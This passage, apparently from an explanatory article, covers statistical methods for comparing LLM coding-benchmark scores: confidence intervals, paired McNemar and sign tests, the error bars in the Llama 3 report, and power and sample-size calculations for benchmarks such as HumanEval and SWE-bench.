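For models A and B, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by less than a percentage point. It matters most for a perfect score, where p(1−p) is zero and the usual interval has no width. Wilson's lower limit is then N/(N + z²), or 164/167.84, so a model that solves every HumanEval problem could still fail about one in 43 problems of the same kind. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Its interval for 180 passes out of 180 starts at 97.9%, whereas the usual interval would start at 100%.

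The Agresti–Coull interval is simpler and does nearly as well. It adds two successes and two failures to the results and then applies the usual method. Model A's score becomes 142 out of 168, and the interval is again 79.1% to 90.0%. Brown and colleagues recommend it above 40 trials because it is easy to calculate and hardly differs from Wilson's. For a perfect score, however, its upper end goes past 100%.

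The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is wider, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extra width as a modest drawback. It rules out only the usual interval and leaves the choice among these three alternatives to the user's preference.

### The Beta posterior

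Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each true score is before the test, and updates it with the results. If all true scores from 0% to 100% are equally plausible beforehand, then after S passes in N problems the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which belongs to a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1.

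For model A, the posterior is Beta(141, 25), and its middle 95% runs from about 79% to 90%. For model B, it is Beta(135, 31), and the middle 95% runs from about 75% to 87%. These limits are within about a tenth of a percentage point of the Wilson limits. For a perfect score, the posterior's lower limit is 97.8%.

Given the prior, the true score has a 95% probability of being inside the Bayesian interval, which is what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean. The prior has little influence here because it counts for as much as two extra problems, one passed and one failed. People usually object that it is arbitrary, since hardly anyone believes that a current model is as likely to solve 10% of HumanEval as 85%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracies clustered around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on very small benchmarks, but the excess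 width shrank quickly as they added questions.

### Comparing two headline scores

Intervals for A and B do not directly answer whether A is better. That takes an interval for the difference. If the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The standard error of the difference between models A and B is √(2.76² + 3.02²), or 4.1 points. The 3.7-point gap is less than one standard error, and the p-value is 0.37. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −4.4 to +11.7 points. From the two percentages alone, a reader can't rule out either that B is better or that A is better by ten points.

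When two models have similar scores, the gap needed for significance at the 5% level depends on how high those scores are:

| Average of the two scores | Standard error of one score (points) | Gap needed (points) | Gap needed (HumanEval problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 85% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8 |

These thresholds apply when the two scores average to the value in the first column, as 146 and 133 problems do for 85%. If A stays at 140, B would have to drop to 126, a gap of 14, because the standard error grows as B's score falls. In either case, A's lead of six problems is less than half the required gap.

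The Bayesian version repeatedly draws a random value from each model's posterior and counts how often A's value is higher than B's, which is in about 81% of draws. This percentage is easier to interpret than a p-value but is no stronger as evidence, because two equally good models would often differ by at least this much.

Both calculations treat the scores as independent, but the two models answered the same 164 problems, which usually makes the uncertainty about the difference smaller. A gap that exceeds the thresholds in the table will therefore usually also be significant in a paired test, which compares the two models' results on each problem. A smaller gap may still be significant in a paired test, so a finding of "not significant" here is provisional.

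### Why overlapping intervals do not settle it

Many readers compare two scores by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo lists this among common practices that do not show which model is best.

If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors (2 × 1.96), but the difference becomes significant at 2.77 (√2 × 1.96). Between those two values, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. Checking for overlap doesn't account for how unlikely it is that both scores are wrong by a large amount in opposite directions. For HumanEval scores around 85%, a difference of 13 problems is significant, but the intervals only separate at 18.

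Another shortcut is to check whether one model's score lies inside the other model's interval. This errs in the opposite direction because it treats one score as exact. At scores around 85%, a gap of nine problems is enough to put one score outside the other model's interval, but it is too small to show that the models differ.

Two models may differ in ability even when a proper test finds no significant difference. The interval for A's lead over B includes zero, but it also includes a lead of 11 points, which would matter to anyone choosing between them. To argue that two models are about equally good, one needs a narrow interval for the difference, close to zero. Headline scores on 164 problems can't provide one, because the interval extends almost five points either way even when both models score 95%.

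### The intervals in the Llama 3 report

Few publications include error bars. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, is an exception and gives the usual 95% interval next to many of its scores.

Since every printed "±" is 1.96 standard errors, a reader can combine two of them directly: the gap must exceed the square root of the sum of their squares. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (92.0 ± 4.2) and Llama 3 405B (89.0 ± 4.8), that is √(4.2² + 4.8²), or 6.4 points. The same calculation for other pairs of HumanEval scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives:

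| Higher score | Lower score | Gap (points) | Gap needed (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92.0 ± 4.2 | Llama 3 405B, 89.0 ± 4.8 | 3.0 | 6.4 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 92.0 ± 4.2 | GPT-4, 86.6 ± 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.7 | No |
| Llama 3 70B, 80.5 ± 6.1 | Mixtral 8×22B, 75.6 ± 6.6 | 4.9 | 9.0 | No |
| Llama 3 70B, 80.5 ± 6.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68.0 ± 7.1 | 12.5 | 9.4 | Yes |
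| Llama 3 8B, 72.6 ± 6.8 | Gemma 2 9B, 54.3 ± 7.6 | 18.3 | 10.2 | Yes |

Meta's text describes the largest models as performing similarly, which fits these numbers. It also claims that the 8B and 70B models outperform others of similar size. On HumanEval, this holds for the 8B model against Gemma, but the 70B model's lead over Mixtral is too small to support the claim. The larger MBPP benchmark does support it, since the 70B model leads Mixtral there by 9.2 points and 5.6 would be enough.

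Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Among the pre-trained models, before instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 58.5 ± 7.5 on HumanEval and Mixtral 8×22B scored 45.1 ± 7.6. The intervals overlap between 51.0% and 52.7%, but the gap of 13.4 points exceeds the 10.7 needed for significance at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.014.

Meta also applied the formula to short exams, where its faults are obvious. Llama 3 405B scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on AP Biology, an American school exam. The error bars on other models' scores imply that this exam had 24 questions, for which Wilson's interval would start at 86%. The same model scored 96.0 ± 7.7 on a quantitative reasoning exam, so the interval extends to almost 104%.

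*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that a normal distribution is the wrong assumption for a score with an upper limit, but calls the formula a good approximation based on preliminary bootstrap experiments. This is weak support, because the bootstrap also had too little coverage in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, and two methods with the same fault tend to agree. Meta also describes its intervals as a lower bound on the real variation, since the choice of questions is only one source of it. The formula accounts for randomness in the answers, but not, for example, for the effect of prompt wording.

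Miller criticises the intervals on two other grounds. Meta used the pass-or-fail formula even for measures that award partial credit, which makes those intervals too wide. On reading tests, the intervals are probably too narrow because the formula doesn't account for questions that share a passage. Neither criticism applies to a single HumanEval run, because its problems are separate and graded pass or fail. The first does apply to a pass@1 score averaged over several samples per problem.

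Wang criticizes such intervals as too loose for comparing models. The HumanEval intervals for the pre-trained models are about ±7 points, so a gap has to be about 10 points to be significant, and many of the gaps in that table are smaller. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has the best score in its group at 37.2%, but Mistral 7B is only 6.7 points behind. Wang adds that the intervals contain no information beyond the score itself, which is true and is also why an outside reader can calculate them for any published score. Meta ran many of the models itself and could have compared their answers problem by problem, which would have given tighter intervals for the differences.

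## Testing two models on the same problems

Two published percentages leave out how often the models agreed. Anyone who has each model's list of passes and failures can find this out by sorting the 164 problems into a two-by-two table. For models A and B in Case 1, it looks like this:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| A fails | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 134 | 30 | 164 |

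The 125 problems that both models solve add the same amount to each score, and the 15 that neither solves add nothing, so the gap comes entirely from the 24 discordant problems, which only one model solves. If a is the number that only A solves and b is the number that only B solves, A's score minus B's is (a − b)/N. Here that is (15 − 9)/164, or 3.7 points.

The agreements don't help to show which model is better either. If A and B are equally good, a discordant problem is as likely to favour A as B, however many other problems they agree on. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A new method succeeds on eight tasks where the old one fails, and fails on one where the old one succeeds. The p-value is 0.039, and the other 11 tasks don't affect it. With 19,991 agreements instead of 11, the p-value would still be 0.039, but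 the gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 0.035, so a statistically significant difference can be tiny.

### A coin flip for each disagreement

Under the null hypothesis, each discordant problem is a fair coin flip between A and B. The p-value is the probability that m = a + b flips would split at least as unevenly as the observed results:

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2^m

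Here s is the smaller of a and b, and C(m, k) is the number of ways the trailing model can win exactly k of the m problems. There are 2^m possible sequences of wins. The factor of 2 is there because B could equally well have been ahead. If a and b are equal, p is 1. Statisticians call this the exact sign test, or the exact McNemar test after Quinn McNemar, who published on such comparisons in 1947.

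In Case 2, A wins all six discordant problems. Six flips have 64 possible sequences, and only two are this one-sided (all A or all B), so p is 2/64, or 0.031. In Case 1, the 24 flips have 16,777,216 possible sequences, of which 5,158,260 are at least as uneven as 15 against 9, so p is 0.31. The lead is six problems in both cases, but it is significant at the 5% level only in Case 2. The calculation from the two headline scores gave p = 0.37 in both cases.

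The same counts give an interval for A's lead. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to solve the same problems. For pass-or-fail results from one run each, the standard error of the gap works out as √(m − (a − b)²/N) / N. That is 3.0 points in Case 1 and 1.5 points in Case 2, compared with 4.1 points when one treats the scores as independent. The 95% interval for A's lead is −2.2 to +9.5 points in Case 1 and +0.8 to +6.5 in Case 2, although six discordant problems are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate.

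### How many problems ahead is enough

The lead that a model needs depends on the number of discordant problems:

| Discordant problems | Least uneven significant split | Net difference (problems) | Gap on HumanEval (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 8 | 4.9 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 10 | 6.1 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 12 | 7.3 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 27–13 | 14 | 8.5 | 0.038 |
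| 50 | 33–17 | 16 | 9.8 | 0.033 |

If the models are equally good, the net difference has a standard deviation of √m, where m is the number of discordant problems, so the required lead is usually slightly more than 2√m. The required lead doesn't rise smoothly with m, because the net difference must be even when m is even and odd when m is odd. With 24 discordant problems, as in Case 1, A would need a lead of 12 (18 to 6), but with 25 it would need a lead of only 11 (18 to 7).

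The table applies to any benchmark with pass-or-fail grades, except for the column in points. A lead of ten problems is 6.1 points on HumanEval, 15.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 2.0 on SWE-bench Verified.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts for five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but many more tests. GPT-4o-mini scored 79.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 73.2% when the prompt also told it that it was an expert developer and asked it to be thorough. The gap is ten problems. The paper gives an odds ratio (a divided by b) of 2.25, which implies a split of 18 to 8, and a p-value of 0.076. With 26 discordant problems, a lead of 12 would have been significant.

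The same model scored 82.9% when the prompt only described an emergency that put someone's job at risk, solving 16 more problems than in the 73.2% condition. The odds ratio implies that the model solved 22 problems only with the emergency prompt and 6 only in the 73.2% condition (p = 0.004). There are about as many discordant problems as in the other comparison, but the lead is much larger. However, Jadhav and colleagues chose the best single-instruction prompt and the worst combination for this test, which makes a low p-value more likely.

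### A minimum of six and a ceiling at 159

Five wins to none gives an exact p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. Two models that disagree on fewer than six problems therefore can't differ significantly on this test, even if the benchmark has 10,000 problems.

This limits how well HumanEval can distinguish strong models. A model that solves 159 of the 164 problems (97.0%) fails only five, so even a perfect score would not be significantly better. If a model solves 158, only a perfect score would be significantly better. If it solves 156 (95.1%), a second model must solve at least 162 to be significantly better. If the second model solves exactly 162, it must also solve every problem that the first one solves, because a split of 7 to 1 has a p-value of 0.07.

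Single runs on HumanEval can therefore hardly ever rank frontier models. The ceiling, the score at which even a perfect model would not be significantly better, is lower on smaller benchmarks. It is 61 of 66 tasks (92.4%) on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 495 of 500 (99.0%) on SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, a model that solves five problems is not significantly better than one that solves none.

### Thresholds from thousands of model pairs

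*Eval-Arena* applies the exact test to every pair of models in its collection. Its thresholds for MBPP, LiveCodeBench and MMLU (a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects) compare with HumanEval's like this:

| Benchmark | Problems | Smallest significant gap (points) | Largest non-significant gap (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 1.12 |
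| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 1.98 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 1.66 |
| LiveCodeBench | 400 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.67 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 13.24 |

The range for HumanEval is so wide because, under the coin-flip formula, the gap needed for significance depends on how many problems the models disagree on. A gap of 4.9 points is eight problems, which is significant only if the models disagree on at most 12. A gap of 9.8 points is 16 problems, which is not significant if they disagree on 60 or more, as in a split of 38 to 22.

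According to the documentation of *Eval-Arena*, models with similar scores almost always disagree on more than about 20 problems, so splits like 6 to 0 hardly ever occur. There are exceptions, since at least one HumanEval pair must have disagreed on 12 or fewer, but the figure makes Case 1 far more realistic than Case 2. The documentation also gives a rule of thumb for HumanEval: a 4-point difference is unlikely to be significant even at the 20% level, whereas a 10-point difference is significant at the 5% level. Between about 5 and 10 points, significance depends on how many problems the two models disagree on.

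On larger benchmarks, this uncertain range is narrower. It runs from 14 to 22 problems on MBPP and from 10 to 19 on LiveCodeBench. The range may start lower on LiveCodeBench because the benchmark is hard. Every model in the collection failed the same 24% of its problems, and a problem that no model solves is never discordant. On MMLU, the smallest significant gap is larger than the largest non-significant one, so the size of the gap is enough to tell whether it is significant, without a table of outcomes.

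The last column shows how well each benchmark detects a real improvement. For a larger and a smaller model from the same series, the gap between their scores is divided by the gap's standard deviation, then by the number of times the size doubles between them. The table gives the median for models between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On HumanEval, doubling a model's size typically raises the score by 1.12 standard deviations, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The typical increase is just large enough on MBPP and far more than large enough on MMLU.

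The maintainers concluded that the number of problems matters most for this ratio and that careful writing has no measurable effect. They consider HumanEval the better-made benchmark, but MBPP has the higher ratio. HumanEval+ has stricter tests than HumanEval and less than half its ratio, and in some series, including Claude 3 and CodeGen2, a larger model scores below a smaller one on it. These results don't establish that the stricter tests are responsible, because a median over a limited number of model series is noisy.

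### Estimating the noise from the score alone

Most readers of a published comparison don't have the results for each problem. Wang found that, for a typical pair of models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1−p)/N)

If the two models' scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times as large, so pairing cancels about half of the variance. When the gap is small, the variance of the difference on one problem nearly equals the share of discordant problems, which only one model solves. The rule therefore also implies that this share should be about p(1−p).

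| Score | Expected discordant problems on HumanEval | Gap needed by Wang's rule (problems) | Gap needed by the exact test with that many discordant problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 13 | 15 |
| 85% | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| 95% | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Models A and B average 83.5%, so we would expect about 23 discordant problems, close to the 24 in Case 1. A reader who knows only the two percentages can therefore guess that the six-problem gap is not significant, and would not expect a table like Case 2.

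By this rule, checking whether one model's score lies inside the other's 95% interval gives roughly the right answer for two typical models on the same problems, because pairing removes about as much noise from the difference as the second score adds.

### Why pairing removes about half the variance

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of problem difficulty. Both models have the same success probability u_i on problem i, and each model's answer is an independent draw with that probability. Across problems, u follows a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, which has mean p and puts much of its weight near 0 and 1. For p = 0.5, about 41% of problems have a success probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if all probabilities were equally common.

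Two models disagree on a problem when one passes and the other fails, which has probability 2u(1−u). Under this distribution, u(1−u) averages p(1−p)/2, so the expected share of problems on which they disagree is p(1−p), which matches the rule. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the share would be 2p(1−p). Under these assumptions, data noise disappears from the difference because the same problems are hard for both models, leaving only prediction noise. Two runs of one model would disagree as often as runs of two different models.

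Real models are not that similar, but Wang found that the Beta distribution fits the measured success rates well, especially after allowing for some problems that every model fails. The rule also held at low temperatures, where data noise is larger than prediction noise and the explanation no longer strictly applies.

Recent figures for software tasks are close to the prediction. In February 2026, Wang's online tables gave a standard error of 2.2 points for a single score on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 for a paired difference, based on 150 models. For SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the figures were 1.6 and 1.5. A difference of 3.7 points (19 tasks) is therefore significant on SWE-bench Verified, as is a difference of 2.9 points (22 tasks) on SWE-bench Pro. Wang notes that both thresholds may be too low because the tasks come in related groups.

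Wang's rule implies that a paired test needs half as many questions as one that treats the scores as independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides a separate check with 40 comparisons of small open models on four benchmarks, none of which tests code. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 1.60 to 2.75. The rule is about right on average but can be well off for a particular pair.

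Wang lists some exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to chance behave more like independent guessers, so the noise is larger than the rule predicts. Two SWE-Fixer results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because the system used a fixed filter where other systems would have drawn a new answer. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, tend to have success probabilities near 0 or 1 on fewer problems than other models with the same score.

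The rule fails badly for closely related models. Kotawala lists the discordant counts for models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b both score about 70%, so the rule predicts roughly 2,500 discordant questions. There are only 52, of which one model gets 32 right and the other gets 20, so the rule makes the standard error about seven times too large. The rule is accurate for Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, where it predicts about 2,850 discordant questions and the actual number is 2,888.

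Researchers often use HumanEval to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and the two may also disagree on far fewer problems than the rule predicts. A gap that looks too small by the rule could then be significant, so it is worth getting the results for each problem and counting the disagreements.

### Exact, mid-p, chi-squared and bootstrap versions

The exact test guarantees that two equally good models will produce a significant result at most 5% of the time. The p-value can take only a few values when there are few discordant problems, so the actual rate is often much lower than 5%, and the test misses real differences as a result. Several other versions try to correct this:

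- The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split from the exact p-value. For 6 to 0, it is 2/64 − 1/64, or 0.016.
- The chi-squared version calculates z = (a − b)/√(a + b) and compares it with 1.96. Squaring z gives the chi-squared statistic.
- The continuity-corrected version first reduces the lead by one, which brings the result close to the exact test.
- The paired bootstrap redraws whole problems, keeping both models' results together, and checks whether the middle 95% of the redrawn gaps includes zero.

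Wang shows that the sign test and the bootstrap both reduce to the chi-squared formula when there are many discordant problems and the gap is not too large. With the numbers common on HumanEval, the versions can disagree:

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-squared | Continuity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–9 (Case 1) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 6–0 (Case 2) | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
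| 5–0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 4–0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
| 18–8 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.0499 | 0.078 |
| 16–6 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.055 |

The minimum of six discordant problems applies only to the exact test and the continuity-corrected chi-squared test. With no losses, five wins are enough for significance under the mid-p test, and four are enough under the uncorrected chi-squared test. On HumanEval, the score at which no other model can do significantly better therefore rises from 159 solved problems to 160 with mid-p and 161 with uncorrected chi-squared.

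The 18–8 row is the JSON comparison by Jadhav and colleagues. They report a p-value of 0.076, which matches the exact test, but their paper gives the chi-squared formula, which produces a p-value just below 0.05 for this split. A reader who recalculated the result from that formula would find the difference significant at the 0.05 level.

The 16–6 row comes from a cancer study with 161 patients, nearly the size of HumanEval. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses it to show that the choice of version can matter even in fairly large samples. The paper also tries a much more complicated exact test that uses the agreements. That test gave a p-value of 0.034 for these patients, almost the same as mid-p, so leaving out the agreements made little difference.

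Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of results. Kotawala simulated 500 problems per comparison and also measured power, the probability of detecting a real difference, in situations where it should have been 80%. HumanEval has 164 problems, which is between the sample sizes used in the two studies.

| Version | Average false-positive rate, 65–100 pairs (Fagerland and colleagues) | Largest deviation from a 5% false-positive rate, 500 problems (Kotawala) | Median power, 500 problems (Kotawala) |
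|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.6% | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Mid-p | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 79% |
| Chi-squared | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 79% |
| Continuity-corrected | 2.5% | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Paired bootstrap | not tested | 0.9 points | 79% |

The versions' false-positive rates in Kotawala's simulation are hard to tell apart, because the simulation had a standard error of about 0.6 points. The exact and continuity-corrected versions had slightly but consistently lower power, and in the worst case they fell about ten points short of the 80% target. With fewer pairs, these two versions are clearly too conservative.

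Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact McNemar test or the continuity-corrected chi-squared test in any situation. They recommend the mid-p test, which never exceeded a 5% false-positive rate in their scenarios, or the uncorrected chi-squared test for anyone who accepts a rate that is often slightly higher (5.4% at most). Their evidence makes mid-p the better default for HumanEval. The exact test is still reasonable for someone who wants a guarantee that the false-positive rate won't exceed 5%, and its thresholds are conservative.

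On a small benchmark, the bootstrap can make a chance difference look significant. If A solves four problems that B fails, and B solves none that A fails, no resample of the 164 problems can put B ahead, and only 1.7% of resamples leave out all four. The 95% bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, and the difference looks significant. But two equally good models that disagree on four problems will split them four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

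Even on a large benchmark, the choice of test can determine whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Kotawala compared Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B led by 0.46 points, with 295 questions that only it answered correctly against 249 that only Llama-3-8B did. Chi-squared and mid-p both gave a p-value of 0.049, the exact test gave 0.054, and the bootstrap interval included zero. P-values of 0.049 and 0.054 are nearly the same evidence, so the result is borderline. Researchers should choose a version of the test before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one gives a p-value below 0.05.

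### What a p-value below 0.05 does not mean

Case 2's p-value of 0.031 does not mean that A has a 97% chance of being better, or that its true lead is 3.7 points.

A significant result may also fail to replicate. If A's true lead were just large enough to reach p = 0.05, a new comparison on 164 similar problems would be significant only about half the time.

*Eval-Arena* lists several well-known code generation papers whose results include gaps of low significance, and adds that this "does not mean wrong". In Case 1, for example, A could still be nine points better than B.

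The p-value also doesn't show what caused a difference. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored from 70.1% to 84.8% on HumanEval+, depending on which of 27 prompts it received. The p-value of 0.004 came from comparing this model with itself, so if two developers test their models with different prompts, a significant difference may come from the prompts.

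## Working out how many problems a comparison needs

A significance test applies to a gap that someone has already measured. A researcher planning a comparison needs to know how large a real difference must be for 164 problems to probably reveal it. That difference is larger than the smallest measured gap that would be significant.

Suppose models A and B disagree on 10% of problems like those in HumanEval, or about 16 out of 164. An observed gap of about 4.8 points, or eight problems, is just significant by the uncorrected chi-squared test. But if one model's true lead were 4.8 points, only about half of all comparisons would show a significant difference.

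By convention, researchers aim for a **power** of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a stated size. The **minimum detectable difference** is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with that probability.

### From a significant gap to a detectable one

Give each problem a value of +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B solves it, and 0 otherwise. The average value is A's lead, δ. The square of each value is 1 for a discordant problem and 0 for any other, so the average square is the discordant share, d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

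σ_D² = d − δ²

Over N problems, the standard error of the lead is σ_D/√N. An observed lead is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. On a normal curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% of comparisons to be significant, the true lead must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D/√N

Because σ_D depends on δ, we need to solve for δ, which gives δ = √(7.85d / (N + 7.85)). The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value that we write as 2.80.

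| Benchmark | Problems | Discordant share | Gap that is significant if observed (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Minimum detectable difference (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 10% | 4.8 | 6.8 | 11 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 20% | 6.8 | 9.6 | 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10% | 2.8 | 3.9 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 20% | 3.9 | 5.6 | 28 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 7.6 | none | none |
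| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 20% | 10.8 | 14.6 | 10 |

For Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 10% discordance, the formula gives a required lead of 10.3 points, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed the share of discordant tasks. Even if A won every discordant task, the exact test would be significant only about 66% of the time, because there would often be fewer than the six discordant tasks it needs.

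These figures assume the chi-squared test. The exact test has slightly less power, and would detect a true lead of 6.8 points on HumanEval about 76% of the time with 10% discordance.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports similar limits for coding agents. It compares harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands. With the exact test and the experiment's disagreement rate, no difference, however large, reaches 80% power on fewer than 55 tasks. On a set of 45 hard tasks, the highest possible power is 62%. These figures imply that two runs disagreed on about 14% of tasks. On a set of 447 tasks, the minimum detectable difference is 5.2 points, compared with 4.9 from the formula above. For a model whose runs disagreed less often, the minimum is 3.7 points on 445 tasks.

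*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports simulations for a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks. The smallest observed gap that can be significant on that set is 12.5 points, which occurs when two agents disagree on six tasks and the same agent solves all six. With the disagreement patterns of real agents, a test has 80% power only if the true gap is at least 20.7 points. On the 33 AssistantBench tasks in this comparison, the six-task minimum is 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents are only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could differ significantly.

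### Choosing the discordant share

The formula requires an estimate of the discordant share before the comparison is run. For two typical models with similar scores, Wang's rule estimates this share as p(1−p), where p is their score. That gives about 25% when both score 50%, 13% at 85% and 5% at 95%. At 95%, the minimum detectable difference on HumanEval is 4.7 points, so one model would have to solve almost every problem on which the two disagree.

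The discordant share for a particular pair of models can differ a lot from Wang's rule. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. For two models with the same score p and a correlation of ρ, the discordant share is 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), which equals Wang's rule when ρ is 0.5. At a score of 85%, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the discordant share from 8% to 18% and the minimum detectable difference on HumanEval from 5.9 to 9.0 points.

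Earlier results for the same or similar models are a better guide than the rule. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, checked this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with separate validation and test questions. Across pairs of models, the agreement rate on the validation questions correlated at 0.99 with the rate on the test questions. When there is no such data, they recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values. For a fine-tuned model and its parent, that range should include some low discordant shares.

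### How many problems a small gap needs

Turned around, the same formula gives the number of problems:

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| True gap (points) | Problems needed, 5% discordance | Problems needed, 10% discordance | Problems needed, 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 4 | 240 | 480 | 970 |

If two models have different outcomes on 10% of problems, detecting a true two-point gap takes about 1,950 problems, twelve times as many as HumanEval has. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,800.

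Card and colleagues found that language researchers were already making comparisons with too few test items. WNLI, one of the tests they examined, has 147 items, slightly fewer than HumanEval, and the best model scored 94.5%. They estimated a minimum detectable difference of 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new best result on WNLI reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. They predicted that only 46% of the improvements they collected across several tests had adequate power.

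### Miller's planning formula

Miller gives a more general version:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The number of problems is n, and the two z terms are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. The term ω² is the data variance of the difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' prediction variances. Models A and B answer each problem K_A and K_B times, and more answers reduce the effect of the prediction variances. With one answer per problem from each model, the three variances add up to σ_D² and the formula is the same as the one above.

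Miller's worked example has no prediction noise. Each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives the variance of the difference as 1/9 and calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions.

The 1/9 is a mistake. The covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the comparison needs about 727 questions. As of February 2026, the archive record for Miller's paper listed only the original version from November 2024, with no correction.

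Miller uses the example to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That minimum is still reasonable for code, because pass-or-fail results from single runs usually include prediction noise, which the example leaves out. By Wang's rule, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,100 problems when both models score around 85%, and about 2,200 when they score around 50%.

### The resolution ratio

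Kotawala turns the required number of problems into a diagnostic for published rankings. N* is the number of problems needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and the resolution ratio is

q = N / N*

Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. Of the 40 comparisons of small open models in that paper, 11 are unresolved: all seven with a gap of two points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps are resolved. One pair would need 1,892 times as many questions as the benchmark has to be resolved.

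Model A's six-problem lead over model B is unresolved in both invented cases. In Case 1, the models disagree on 24 problems, the number of problems needed (N*) is about 850, and q is 0.19. In Case 2, they disagree on only six problems, and A wins all of them. This lead is statistically significant but still unresolved, with N* at about 207 and q at 0.79.

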